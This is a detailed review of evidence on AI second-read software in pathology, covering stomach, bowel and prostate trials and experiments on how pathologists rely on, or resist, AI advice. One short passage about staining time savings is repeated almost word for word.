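Ko and colleagues estimate that the daily check detected 17 to 30 times as many errors as the older methods. The lower figure is the product of two increases. Each pathologist reviewed about six times as many slides a month, and each reviewed slide was about three times as likely to contain an error (8 errors in 814 slides, compared with 18 in 5,209). The first increase is mostly extra work. The second is evidence that the algorithm picks slides with errors more often than chance would, though the estimate is rough because it is based on eight errors.

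The trial also moved the review from a month later to the next day. Ko and colleagues say reviewers often let small discrepancies go when they found them a month later. Rereading random slides the next day might also have led to some revisions, but the trial didn't test that.

### The eight corrections

In three of the eight errors, the pathologist had overlooked a piece of tissue under the microscope. One patient had been diagnosed with low-grade adenoma and another with inflammation of the rectum, but both turned out to have rectal cancer. In the third patient, the pathologist had reported a harmless hyperplastic polyp, but the overlooked piece had low-grade dysplasia.

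Only one error involved a difficult diagnosis. The pathologist had called a stomach biopsy chronic gastritis, and the algorithm marked a region as dysplasia. The pathologist looked again, withdrew the report, ordered deeper sections and asked a colleague, then revised the diagnosis to probable low-grade dysplasia.

The other four were clerical:

- A report on a bowel polyp said that the edge of the specimen was free of tumour but left out the diagnosis itself, low-grade adenoma. The software found no keyword, counted the report as negative and recorded a disagreement.
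- Someone entered "low-grade adenoma" by mistake in the report of a hyperplastic polyp. Pathologists often report both when a biopsy has several pieces, so nobody could have spotted the error from the text alone.
- Two specimens from one patient, from the caecum and the sigmoid colon, arrived in reverse order, and the pathologist assigned the adenoma to the wrong one. The software identified the slides by the codes on their labels, so both came up as disagreements. Ko and colleagues count this as two errors.

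These clerical errors are a stronger reason to check after the diagnosis than the argument about bias. An algorithm that shows its result first can't catch a typing error made afterwards. A laboratory that prefers a concurrent read could still have the algorithm compare the image with the finished report.

Two-way alerts caught only one error that a system looking for missed disease would not have caught. This was the mistakenly entered adenoma, where the pathologist's diagnosis was more serious than the algorithm's. The swapped specimens would have raised an alert in either direction. The one additional correction came from a category with 585 disagreements. It may have spared the patient an unnecessary early colonoscopy, but a laboratory short of time could reasonably start with the other 1,946 disagreements.

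Restricting the check to benign diagnoses, as Galen Second Read does for prostate biopsies, would have skipped one of the two rectal cancers, because the pathologist had reported an adenoma.

### Which slides the pathologists reviewed

The pathologists were supposed to review the disagreements first, but they reviewed 814 slides, less than a third of the number of disagreements (2,531). Ko and colleagues write only that the reviews followed "the operating plan". That plan may have been to recheck every slide that either the algorithms or the pathologists had called malignant, including those on which they agreed. In the paper's tables, the algorithms called 793 slides malignant and the pathologists called another 21 malignant, which makes exactly 814.

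The match could be a coincidence, and it can't explain all eight corrections, because six were disagreements between dysplasia and negative, which fall outside the malignant group. If the 814 were that group, pathologists must also have reviewed some of the 1,844 such disagreements without counting them. The alert yield is therefore uncertain. It is 1% if the 814 include every slide they reviewed, and lower if they don't.

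The daily check probably missed many more than eight errors. At the rate found by the random reviews, 26,080 slides would contain about 90 discrepancies, roughly ten of them moderate. The daily check corrected two moderate errors and one severe one. The estimate of ten is based on only two moderate discrepancies in the random reviews, so it could easily be several times too high or too low, but the trial provides no evidence that the check found most of the mistakes.

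### Diseases outside the algorithm's training

Neuroendocrine tumours arise from hormone-producing cells, and the algorithms were not trained to recognise them. Ko and colleagues had first tried a fourth, "uncategorised" class for these tumours and others that did not fit the other three classes, but they dropped it because the diseases in it were so different that it made the classification worse. In the trial, the algorithms classified 11 of the 16 neuroendocrine slides as negative and the other five as malignant, four of them apparently because of inflammation in the tissue.

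The keyword search still has an uncategorised class, which the algorithm can't produce. When a pathologist reports a neuroendocrine tumour, which falls into that class, the software therefore always records a disagreement. If the pathologist overlooks the tumour, both results will usually be negative and no alert appears.

The stomach algorithm also classified a suspected MALT lymphoma, a slow-growing cancer of immune cells, as negative, and the heatmap showed no colour. Ko and colleagues report that it classified no slide in the pathologists' malignant class as negative. The keyword search must therefore have put this report in another class, probably because the pathologist described the findings without naming a firm diagnosis. The published predictive value for the stomach also fits only if the report was counted as negative. If so, the software recorded that the pathologist and the algorithm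 agreed the slide was negative, even though the pathologist suspected lymphoma.

Serrated lesions are a more common gap in the checking. The trial included 230 slides with sessile serrated lesions, which can develop into bowel cancer and can look much like harmless hyperplastic polyps. These lesions count as negative under the keyword rules, and the algorithm classified 192 of the slides as negative. A pathologist who mistook one for a hyperplastic polyp would usually get no alert from the software.

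The algorithm can also fail to flag very small lesions, even from diseases it was trained to recognize. In two slides with dysplasia, one high-grade and one low-grade, the first network marked the lesion correctly on the heatmap, but the second network, which classifies the whole slide, labeled it negative. Small lesions are among those pathologists are most likely to overlook, and a pathologist who had missed either of these would have received no alert and had no reason to open the heatmap.

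Ko and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't detect cases that both the pathologist and the algorithm miss, and rely on its high negative predictive value to keep them rare. That value, measured against the pathologists' own diagnoses, was 99.98% for the stomach but only 92.99% for the bowel. Yuan and colleagues looked for such shared misses in 1,418 bowel slides. Pathologists missed 25 and their AI missed one, with no overlap. This is encouraging, although the AI helped set the study's reference standard.

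One possible remedy is to train software to recognise common tissue and flag anything unusual. The Pathologist's *AI Versus GI Disease* describes such a system, tested on 5,423 slides of stomach and bowel biopsies from hospitals in Berlin and Munich. The ten most frequent diagnoses covered 90% of cases, and 56 rarer ones, including cancers, made up the rest. The system identified rare diseases with high accuracy without training on them. As a second reader, it would still need to raise few false alarms, since unusual tissue is often harmless.

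### The first year of routine use

Seegene put the system into routine use in March 2022. KAIST, the university that helped develop the models, described them as "currently in service" in *AI now assists pathologists in detecting cancerous cells and making accurate diagnoses* (July 2023). It gave their accuracy as 96.0% for the stomach and 95.3% for the bowel, but those figures come from tests before the trial. Accuracy in the trial was lower, at 89.8% for the stomach and 90.8% for the bowel.

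Yoo, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported on the system's first year in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Daily Quality Control System for the Histologic Diagnosis*. The laboratory received 844,906 stomach and bowel slides but scanned only 67.7% of them because of scanner failures and other errors, so about a third had no second read. In the trial, it had scanned nearly all slides.

The algorithms analysed 557,672 slides and disagreed with the pathologist on 42,760 (7.7%). To find out how many of these disagreements were real errors, Yoo and colleagues reviewed all 454 slides with disagreements that two pathologists encountered over 40 working days. The pathologists had misdiagnosed 25 of them (5.5%). The workload was modest, at about six disagreements per pathologist per day.

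This is better evidence than the trial's because the team reviewed all the disagreements in the sample. It also suggests that pathologists in the trial left many misdiagnoses uncorrected. If 5.5% of the trial's 2,531 disagreements were misdiagnoses, there were about 140, and pathologists corrected eight.

The same gap seems to have continued in routine use. If 5.5% of the year's 42,760 disagreements were misdiagnoses, there would have been about 2,350. But when Yoo and colleagues compared revised diagnoses, they found only 14 from the system and seven from conventional methods. If those 14 cover the whole year, pathologists revised fewer than one in 100 of the errors the software flagged. Many of the errors may have been too minor to justify a new report, and the two pathologists may have been unusual. Pathologists may also have left most disagreements on the list unopened. A check after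 sign-out is easy to neglect because the report has already gone out and pathologists have the next day's slides to read.

When pathologists did act, they took 3.6 days on average, compared with 38.7 by conventional methods. One correction was to a signet ring cell carcinoma that a pathologist had diagnosed as gastritis. In this cancer, single malignant cells can scatter through the stomach lining and are easy to overlook, so finding the cancer early could matter a great deal to the patient.

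### A similar check in Wales

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested Ibex's stomach software at three Welsh health boards between March and June 2025. Pathologists first completed their reports from scanned slides without AI. The software then analysed the same cases, and at least two experts discussed each disagreement, knowing both the pathologist's and the software's findings. Ibex employees co-wrote the study.

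In the Welsh study, the software led to the discovery of eight missed lesions among 848 cases. One was a stomach cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer; antibody staining confirmed the cancer. The other seven were intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that raises the risk of cancer. Seegene's system counts metaplasia as negative, so it is not designed to flag such cases. The Welsh study found one missed cancer in 848 cases and the Korean trial found two in 12,734 patients, too few to show that either system is better.

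The Welsh software also raised false alerts in 39 cases. If pathologists had received only those and the eight correct alerts, the yield would have been about 17%, far above Seegene's. Metaplasia accounts for most of the difference in what the software found, and some laboratories might not amend a report for a small patch of it.

Ibex had trained this software to distinguish 34 groups of tissue, compared with three classes for Seegene's. It flagged both neuroendocrine tumours in the study and three of the four low-grade lymphomas. The fourth, a recurrent MALT lymphoma, didn't trigger the lymphoma alert, but the software marked the area as highly suspicious for malignancy and the heatmap highlighted it for the pathologist. Six cases are too few to measure detection rates, but broader training does appear to narrow the gap in detection found in the Korean trial.

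Aslam and colleagues report that the software detected all 40 malignancies. However, they accepted the original diagnosis whenever the software agreed with it, so the 40 can't include any malignancy that both the pathologist and the software missed.

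## Prospective comparisons of diagnoses before and after the AI result is shown

A laboratory can measure how a second read affects current patients by having pathologists record a diagnosis before and after they see the algorithm's result. Browning, Colling and colleagues ran the main study of this kind, Articulate Pro, at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol, and reported it in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026). Eleven specialist urological pathologists reported 1,613 prostate cases over about two years from June 2022, while the hospitals introduced Paige Prostate in steps. The paper labels the hospitals sites A, B and C, in random order.

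| Phase | When pathologists saw the result | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| 2 | After their own diagnosis (pilot) | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | After their own diagnosis | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| 4 | Whenever they liked | 336 | 157 | 111 |

In the third phase, pathologists finished each case without AI, including any extra stains, deeper sections or second opinions, and locked their report in the study's software. They then opened the Paige Prostate result, which marked suspicious areas and suggested a grade. Pathologists saw every result, so this was a staged read, although Browning and colleagues call it a second read.

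The protocol required pathologists to adjudicate a disagreement before sign-out if the software's result would have changed the diagnosis from benign to cancer or ASAP, or the reverse. They also had to adjudicate differences in the highest Grade Group, except those between Grade Groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect immediate treatment. Pathologists could adjudicate by ordering immunohistochemistry or asking a colleague.

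### Twenty-one changed reports

Pathologists changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%) in the staged phase at sites A and B. They raised the Grade Group in 12, lowered it in seven, and changed a benign diagnosis to Grade Group 1 cancer in one and to ASAP in another.

A board of pathologists and treating specialists at each site judged that five of the changes could have affected treatment. The man with the new cancer diagnosis went on active surveillance, meaning regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment. The man with ASAP continued to have blood tests, with a lower threshold for another biopsy. One man moved from Grade Group 2 to 3, which ruled out surveillance, and had his prostate removed. Another moved from 3 to 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting. The fifth moved from 3 to 2 and could have chosen surveillance, but had treatment anyway. Five in 386 is 1.3%, but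 with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

The software's own grading can explain only some of the 19 grade changes, because in 10 of them the final grade differed from the one the software had proposed. In two cases, the software proposed a higher grade than the pathologist's, but the final grade was lower. In another, the software and the pathologist had both chosen Grade Group 4, and a colleague's opinion led to a final grade of 3. In 18 of the 19, the final grade matched the second pathologist's.

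The software mostly helped by sending cases to a colleague. But specialists often disagree about grade. When the study's pathologists graded the same test cases beforehand, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Second opinions on cases where the software agreed with the pathologist might therefore have changed some grades too. The study didn't make that comparison, so it can't show how much better the software was than random selection at choosing cases.

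The adjudications took a lot of work. The protocol required them in 142 cases (37%), and pathologists chose to adjudicate another 16. There were about eight adjudications for each changed report and 32 for each change that might have affected treatment. Most of them were about grade, on which the software and the pathologist differed in 114 of 281 graded cancers.

Checking only benign diagnoses would have been much less work. Pathologists first called 67 cases benign, and the software appears to have flagged 24 of them, including the two whose diagnoses changed. The alert yield would have been about 8%, almost the same as at CorePlus, but two changes are too few to conclude much from the similarity.

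Site C abandoned the staged phase after 11 cases because data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long. Much of that time went to the study's paperwork and to alerts about grade. Alerts limited to benign diagnoses would have affected about 6% of the cases at the other two sites, so the failure at site C is weak evidence about whether a laboratory could manage a second read limited in this way.

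### The focus the pathologist had already seen

In the patient whose diagnosis changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had noticed a tiny abnormal focus before opening the software's result. The pathologist thought it was probably benign and considered ordering immunohistochemistry to support that view. But they knew the software would analyse the slide next, and expected it to mark the focus as suspicious, which would support ordering the stain. They locked a benign report without ordering it.

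The software marked the focus. The laboratory then applied a combined stain for p63, which labels basal cells, and AMACR, a protein that prostate cancer cells usually make in excess. The final diagnosis was Grade Group 1 cancer.

Browning and colleagues write that the pathologist in this case would have requested the stain anyway if no AI result had been coming. If so, the hospital would have found the cancer without the software, although the study's totals make it look like a missed cancer that the software caught. This was the only one of the 386 cases in which a benign diagnosis became cancer, so Articulate Pro has no clear example of the software finding a cancer that the pathologist had overlooked.

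The case also suggests that hiding the result may not keep the first read independent. The pathologist had not seen the software's result but acted differently because they knew it was coming, even though the protocol told pathologists to order any stains before locking the report. Discordance alerts could have the same effect.

Counting the missed cancers that a second read catches can make it look useful when it does harm. Suppose pathologists put off ordering stains for ten small cancers because they expect the software to flag any cancer, and it flags eight. The laboratory will record eight missed cancers caught by the second read. Without the software, the pathologists would have ordered the stains and found all ten. If they are reassured when the software flags nothing, the other two patients will receive a benign diagnosis.

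We don't know how often pathologists postpone stains in this way, because the evidence is one pathologist's account of one case. Others may have become more careful. At site A, ASAP made up 9.2% of diagnoses in the staged phase, up from 6.0% before the software arrived. The difference could be chance, but Browning and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have looked harder, or over-thought cases, to avoid the software finding something they had missed. They conclude that it is too simple to describe AI as picking up cancers that people missed.

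### Trust in a negative result

The software did not flag 54 cases in the staged phase. The final report was ASAP in nine of these and cancer in two, so about a fifth of the unflagged cases were not benign. By contrast, da Silva and colleagues reported a negative predictive value of 100% per patient in Brazil.

Some of the gap comes from how the studies treated ASAP. Paige Prostate has no separate category for it, and pathologists often disagree about which cases qualify, so a few of the nine may not have been real misses. The two cancers are harder to explain this way. The pathologists found them unaided, and a reader who had already seen a negative AI result might have looked less closely.

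Eight of the 11 pathologists answered the survey at the end of the study. All eight agreed that, for most cases, they felt confident an unflagged case would prove benign on review, and that the software did not generally miss suspicious areas. As a group, they ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. Confidence about "most" cases is consistent with being right four times in five, so it is a poor reason to relax on any particular slide. The three pathologists who didn't answer may have been less enthusiastic.

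The accuracy figures themselves depend on what pathologists did with the result. The reference standard was the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing the software's output, so joint misses again counted as correct negatives. In the concurrent phase, the software could also influence the diagnosis from the start. At the two sites that completed both phases, the software disagreed with the final report much less often in the concurrent phase:

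| Sites A and B | Staged phase | Concurrent phase |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 386 | 493 |
| Flagged, but final report benign | 22 | 13 |
| Unflagged, but final report cancer or ASAP | 11 | 2 |
| Total disagreements | 33 (8.5%) | 15 (3.0%) |

A drop this large is unlikely to be chance. At site A, the confidence intervals for specificity don't overlap: they are 42% to 74% in the staged phase and 80% to 96% in the concurrent phase. Browning and colleagues nevertheless attribute the lower specificity in the staged phase mainly to the small number of benign cases.

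Over-reliance on the software would produce such a drop. If pathologists lean towards a result they have already seen, they will call more doubtful tissue benign when the software hasn't flagged it, and the software will then appear correct when judged against the final report. But the two phases covered different patients, and unusually cautious reading in the staged phase could have inflated the number of disagreements there. The drop suggests, but doesn't prove, that seeing the result first influenced the diagnoses.

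Browning and colleagues found no significant difference in the mix of diagnoses between the concurrent phase and the period without AI, but this is evidence only against large shifts. Ten extra missed cancers among the 604 concurrent cases would have raised the share of benign diagnoses by less than two percentage points. That share changed by 2 to 11 points depending on the site, presumably because the patients differed.

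Adjudication also had a weakness, because the second pathologist knew the conclusions of both the first pathologist and the software. The paper defends this as normal practice, since pathologists who consult a colleague usually explain what they are unsure about. But someone who knows both answers may settle on a compromise. In all four changed cases where the pathologist and the software were at least two Grade Groups apart, the final grade fell between them. The middle grade may have been correct each time, but it would take a blinded review to tell.

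The British government's health department funded the study, and Paige was its industrial partner. Browning and colleagues disclose that one co-author worked for Paige during the study and another still did at publication. Paige's staff helped with the design and the manuscript but not with the statistical analysis, so the statistical results are better protected from the company's influence than their interpretation is.

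### Turnaround and staining with a concurrent read

The staged phase was not meant to save time, and the paper doesn't report turnaround for it. The workload results compare the concurrent phase with the period before the software arrived. Turnaround here is the time from the laboratory's receipt of the biopsy to sign-out.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround without AI | 163 hours | 134 hours | 303 hours |
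| Mean turnaround with concurrent read | 131 hours | 140 hours | 274 hours |
| Adjusted change (95% confidence interval) | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |
| Cases with stain requests, without AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with stain requests, with concurrent read | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

Turnaround time fell by a statistically significant amount only at site A. All four pathologists there became faster, and most of the time was saved after the case reached the pathologist. Site A had also fully connected the software to its laboratory system. At site B, a second pathologist routinely reports every case, and the team times sign-out to suit the treatment-planning meeting, so finishing the first read earlier may not mean the report is issued sooner. Site C saved almost as much time as site A on average, but it had fewer cases,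 and only two of the four pathologists in its concurrent phase had taken part in the first phase.

Fewer stains can explain only part of the 30-hour drop in average turnaround at site A. About 15 fewer cases in every 100 needed them, so if a stain delays a report by two days, that would cut the average by about seven hours. The rest may have come from pathologists deciding sooner, or from other changes at the hospital over two years. Browning and colleagues know of no major change in how the hospitals processed or reported biopsies, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out smaller ones.

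These hours also include time spent waiting, so they are a poor measure of how long pathologists work. *Artificial intelligence for advance requesting of immunohistochemistry in diagnostically uncertain prostate biopsies* is a better guide to working time. It found that cases with stain requests took 33.4 minutes on average and the others took 17.9. At that difference, staining 15 fewer cases in every 100 would save a pathologist nearly four hours. The true saving is probably smaller, because cases that need stains are already harder.

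Given that difference, 15 fewer stained cases in every 100 would save a pathologist nearly four hours. The true saving is probably smaller, because cases that need stains are harder to begin with.

Stain requests fell significantly at all three sites, even after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. This is the study's most consistent result, and it fits an earlier reader study of the same software, *Artificial intelligence–assisted cancer diagnosis improves the efficiency of pathologists in prostatic biopsies*, in which requests fell by about 20%. Only one of the eight pathologists in the Articulate Pro survey thought the software might reduce staining. Three were concerned that it might influence their grading, three were not and two were neutral. These answers can't settle whether it does if the pathologists didn't notice the fall in their own stain requests.

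Whether ordering fewer stains is good for patients depends on which stains pathologists skip. They lose little by skipping one that would only confirm an obvious cancer. But a pathologist who sees no flag on a doubtful focus may also skip a stain that might have revealed a cancer. The pathologist with the tiny focus was already relying on the software to decide whether to order a stain. Browning and colleagues plausibly attribute the fall in stains to greater certainty, but they did not follow patients to find out whether that certainty was justified.

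The trade magazine CLP, citing the technology company Tempus, reported that turnaround in the study fell by "nearly a day". This is close to the average across the three sites weighted by number of cases, about 20 hours, but a hospital that works like site B might save nothing. Browning and colleagues also cite *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025), a small retrospective pilot in which reports came 24 hours sooner with Paige Prostate.

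Their projections for Britain are too optimistic. The researchers estimate that the software could improve the reports of 3,000 to 5,000 patients a year and save 100,000 days of waiting. The first estimate is based on the staged phase and assumes that every change was an improvement. To reproduce it, British laboratories would have to adjudicate roughly 26,000 to 37,000 cases a year. The second is based on the time saved in the concurrent phase, which required no adjudication, so a hospital can't count on both benefits from the same workflow.

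At least two of the three hospitals have adopted AI-assisted prostate diagnosis for the long term. The study doesn't show how much time they would lose by withholding the AI result until after the first diagnosis, because it didn't compare turnaround times with and without this delay.

### Staining in the CONFIDENT-P trial

*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch trial that tested more directly whether AI can replace some immunohistochemistry. The trial assigned 82 patients to one of two workflows, which alternated every two weeks. In the control group, pathologists read ordinary slides together with antibody stains. In the AI group, they read the ordinary slides with Paige Prostate's help and requested stains only when needed.

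The AI group used about 45% less staining per patient with cancer, and 59% less when counted by slide. This saved €1,700 over the trial, or 34 stains at €50 each. Pathologists said they were confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with AI and 56% without it.

But the two groups differed in staining policy as well as software, since one had stains from the start and the other had them on request. A laboratory can switch to ordering stains on request without buying AI, so part of the saving must come from the change in policy. The three English hospitals provide a fairer test in this respect because their pathologists already ordered stains selectively before they had the software.

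Pathologists in CONFIDENT-P treated negative results more cautiously than those in Articulate Pro. They requested stains for every slide on which they saw no cancer, whatever the software had found. The savings therefore came from slides where cancer was visible, and the stains on the other slides remained as a check for cancers that both the pathologist and the software had missed. A laboratory using AI as a second reader could keep this safeguard, but it would give up the savings on benign slides.

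The software did not make reading faster. Pathologists took a median of 139 seconds per ordinary slide with it and 112 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. ISRCTN's *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence assistance in pathology workflow* lists Paige and the Dutch Hanarth fund as funders of the research.

### Three-step reading in two Dutch hospitals

*Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026) also used a staged read. Between January and June 2025, three specialist pathologists at two Dutch hospitals assessed biopsies from 130 consecutive cases. Each biopsy had one reader, who read it first unaided and then again with the help of the Paige Prostate software. The analysis covered 283 biopsy entries, 182 of which contained tumour.

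As in England, specialists rarely changed their minds about whether a patient had cancer. Their unaided and assisted readings agreed on this in 279 of the 283 entries, and the four differences all involved Grade Group 1 tumours.

The Dutch pathologists changed the grade far more often, in 30 of the 182 entries with tumour (16.5%), including six changes of two Grade Groups. In Articulate Pro, pathologists changed the grade in about 6% of cancers. Part of the difference comes from how changes were counted, because a changed grade on one biopsy doesn't always alter the patient's highest grade. The Dutch pathologists also revised their own readings, whereas a colleague usually gave an opinion on the English cases. That colleague often chose a grade other than the software's, so a second opinion might have reversed some of the Dutch changes.

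Eleven of the 30 changes were between Grade Groups 1 and 2, which can affect treatment. The study concludes that AI may make patient management more accurate, but its design can't support that conclusion. It used the unaided reading as the reference standard, so every change counted as an error. No independent expert judged which reading was better. The pathologists also became more confident in their grading, but agreement alone can raise confidence.

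### Other work from 2026

The October 2026 review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* singles out CONFIDENT-P in its discussion of prospective work on prostate pathology. According to the review, the evidence is strong enough to justify supervised trials in working laboratories, but weaker as proof that the software is useful everywhere.

Outside the prostate, *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system*, published in March 2026, describes a staged read of stomach biopsies in which pathologists classified each biopsy and then immediately saw the software's result. But this was a reader study, and the pathologists had no clinical information. The malignant samples also included only tumour types the software had been trained on, so the study didn't test how pathologists would respond to its results on tumour types absent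 from its training data.

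## Controlled experiments on over-reliance and the order of reading

In an experiment, researchers have a reference diagnosis for every case, so they can count how often pathologists abandon a correct judgement because of the software's wrong advice. Such errors may go unnoticed in routine work.

Pathologists can undermine a second read by giving up a correct diagnosis after a false alert, rejecting a correct alert, taking the absence of an alert as confirmation, or reading less carefully because they know a check will follow. Recording a diagnosis first could make them more resistant to false alerts, but also to correct ones. Most experiments measure how people respond to advice they can see, so there is much less evidence on the effects of seeing no alert or expecting a check.

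### Wrong advice about tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real cell detector trained on one set of breast cancer images. It was accurate on about half of the test images and made large errors on many of the others.

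Laboratories use this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% cut-off. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts moved to the AI's side of the cut-off. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in 38. By this measure the advice caused more errors than it corrected, although it brought the estimates closer to the truth on average.

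The 38 harmful reversals are 7% of all assisted estimates, which is probably where the 7% cited by The Pathologist comes from. But this isn't w, the chance that a pathologist accepts a false alert, because the 560 estimates include those for which the AI was right. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cut-off for at most half of the images, or 280 estimates, then experts who were initially right when the AI was wrong switched to the wrong answer at least 14% of the time. At that rate, the 97 false alerts in the worked example would produce at least 13 wrong revisions instead of 7. However, some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice, because people who estimate by eye give slightly different answers each time, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

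Time pressure did not make harmful reversals more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates when short of time. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the same pattern among mammography readers.

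Unlike at sign-out, the experts had no clinical information, and estimating a percentage isn't much like searching a slide for a few malignant glands. Two weeks after giving their own answer, they looked at the image afresh with the AI's estimate beside it, so in practice this was a concurrent read. The experiment shows that wrong advice can displace a judgement an expert is able to get right, but not whether the experts would have kept that judgement if they had recorded it just before seeing the AI's estimate.

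### Wrong advice about whole slides

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to routine diagnosis. Eight French pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. They classified each slide as non-dysplastic, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. In the assisted round, they saw the AI's classification, a confidence score and a heatmap alongside the slide. Their sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% without AI to 88.8% with it.

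The AI missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Each pathologist read all six with its help. In these 48 readings, they missed the cancer 19 times, including five times when the same pathologist had diagnosed it without AI. They read the other 29 correctly, so they had made at most 34 correct diagnoses alone and lost at least 15% of them with AI. That share is close to the lower limit from the tumour-cell experiment, but the estimate rests on only five readings. The AI's confidence score was low on all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists still followed its classification.

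A system that raises alerts in both directions, like Seegene's, could have caused those five errors, but a second read that checks only benign diagnoses could not have, because the pathologist would already have diagnosed carcinoma. The task was fairly realistic because the pathologists worked with whole slides and ordinary diagnostic categories, but they had no clinical information and no patient was waiting for the result.

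A 2020 liver cancer study, *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, reports much larger effects. On the hardest cases, pathologists were right 76% of the time without help, 95% with help when the model was right, and 31% with help when it was wrong. On easier cases, the figures were 92%, 98% and 65%. The drops to 31% and 65% exaggerate the harm from wrong advice, because the unaided figures cover all cases of a given difficulty, while the cases the model got wrong were probably harder than average for people too.

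*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) defines harm more strictly, counting a case only if the pathologist was right unaided, saw a wrong prediction and then adopted it. In 120 readings where the model was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in 26, including 22 where they had also been right unaided. The other 94 don't all count as harm, because the pathologists had already got some of them wrong on their own.

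### Answering before the advice appears

These pathology experiments compared reading with and without AI. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of reading. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the results and could revise it, as in a staged read.

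| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that readers called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The accuracy figures for right and wrong advice cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to mostly agree. On those findings, readers who answered before seeing the AI's advice seem to have been misled a little less by wrong advice and helped a little less by right advice. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so the two groups ended up almost equally accurate. With so few readers, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

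The evidence is stronger that readers who answered first agreed less often with the AI overall. But this difference came mostly from findings that needed no urgent care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, readers called it present 67% of the time if they saw the AI's result with the image and 65% if they answered first. Readers in both groups may have examined critical findings more carefully. If pathologists are equally careful about cancer, the order may matter less than the overall results suggest.

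Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay people. Answering before seeing the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, made predictions slightly more accurate in another and had no detectable effect in the third. More recently, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a protective effect among trainee teachers judging classroom scenarios. These experiments support the general idea behind a second read, but their tasks had little in common with pathology.

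People who answer before seeing AI feedback can still change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave an answer before receiving any AI feedback. Wrong feedback then lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives enough detail to estimate w. Ear specialists and trainees diagnosed images taken inside the ear, then saw the AI's recommendation. When their diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to a wrong one in 13 cases out of a total of between 32 and 46 (28% to 41%). Pathologists seem to have accepted a similar share of false alerts, roughly 30%, in the Brazilian study of Paige Prostate.

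The order of reading can also influence the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* compared a conversational AI that gave its opinion before the clinician did with one that gave it afterwards and could see what the clinician had written. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of sampled cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it went second. An image classifier that analyses only the slide doesn't have this problem, but a laboratory that used a language model as a second reader would need to hide the pathologist's report until the model had finished its own reading.

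### Rejecting correct advice

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's results revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. In 47 of the revisions, the AI had flagged a finding that the radiologist had not identified. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so they must have rejected a lot of correct advice.

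Leiby, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *iSight*, asked eight pathologists to judge antibody stains in 200 images, first alone and then with an AI's assessment. On the images with reference labels, the AI was more accurate than the pathologists' first answers. For example, it was right 79% of the time about where in the cell the stain appeared, compared with 68% for the pathologists. After they saw the AI's assessment, agreement between the pathologists rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on one set of images and from 0.74 to 0.76 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of them must therefore have changed their answers, but these figures don't show how often the pathologists rejected correct advice from the AI.

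The clinicians in the ear study were much more willing to change their minds than the radiologists. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of disagreements, and at least 84% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong. They had good reason to, because the AI was right in at least three quarters of the disagreements. Professors accepted its recommendations less often (66%) than senior trainees (84%).

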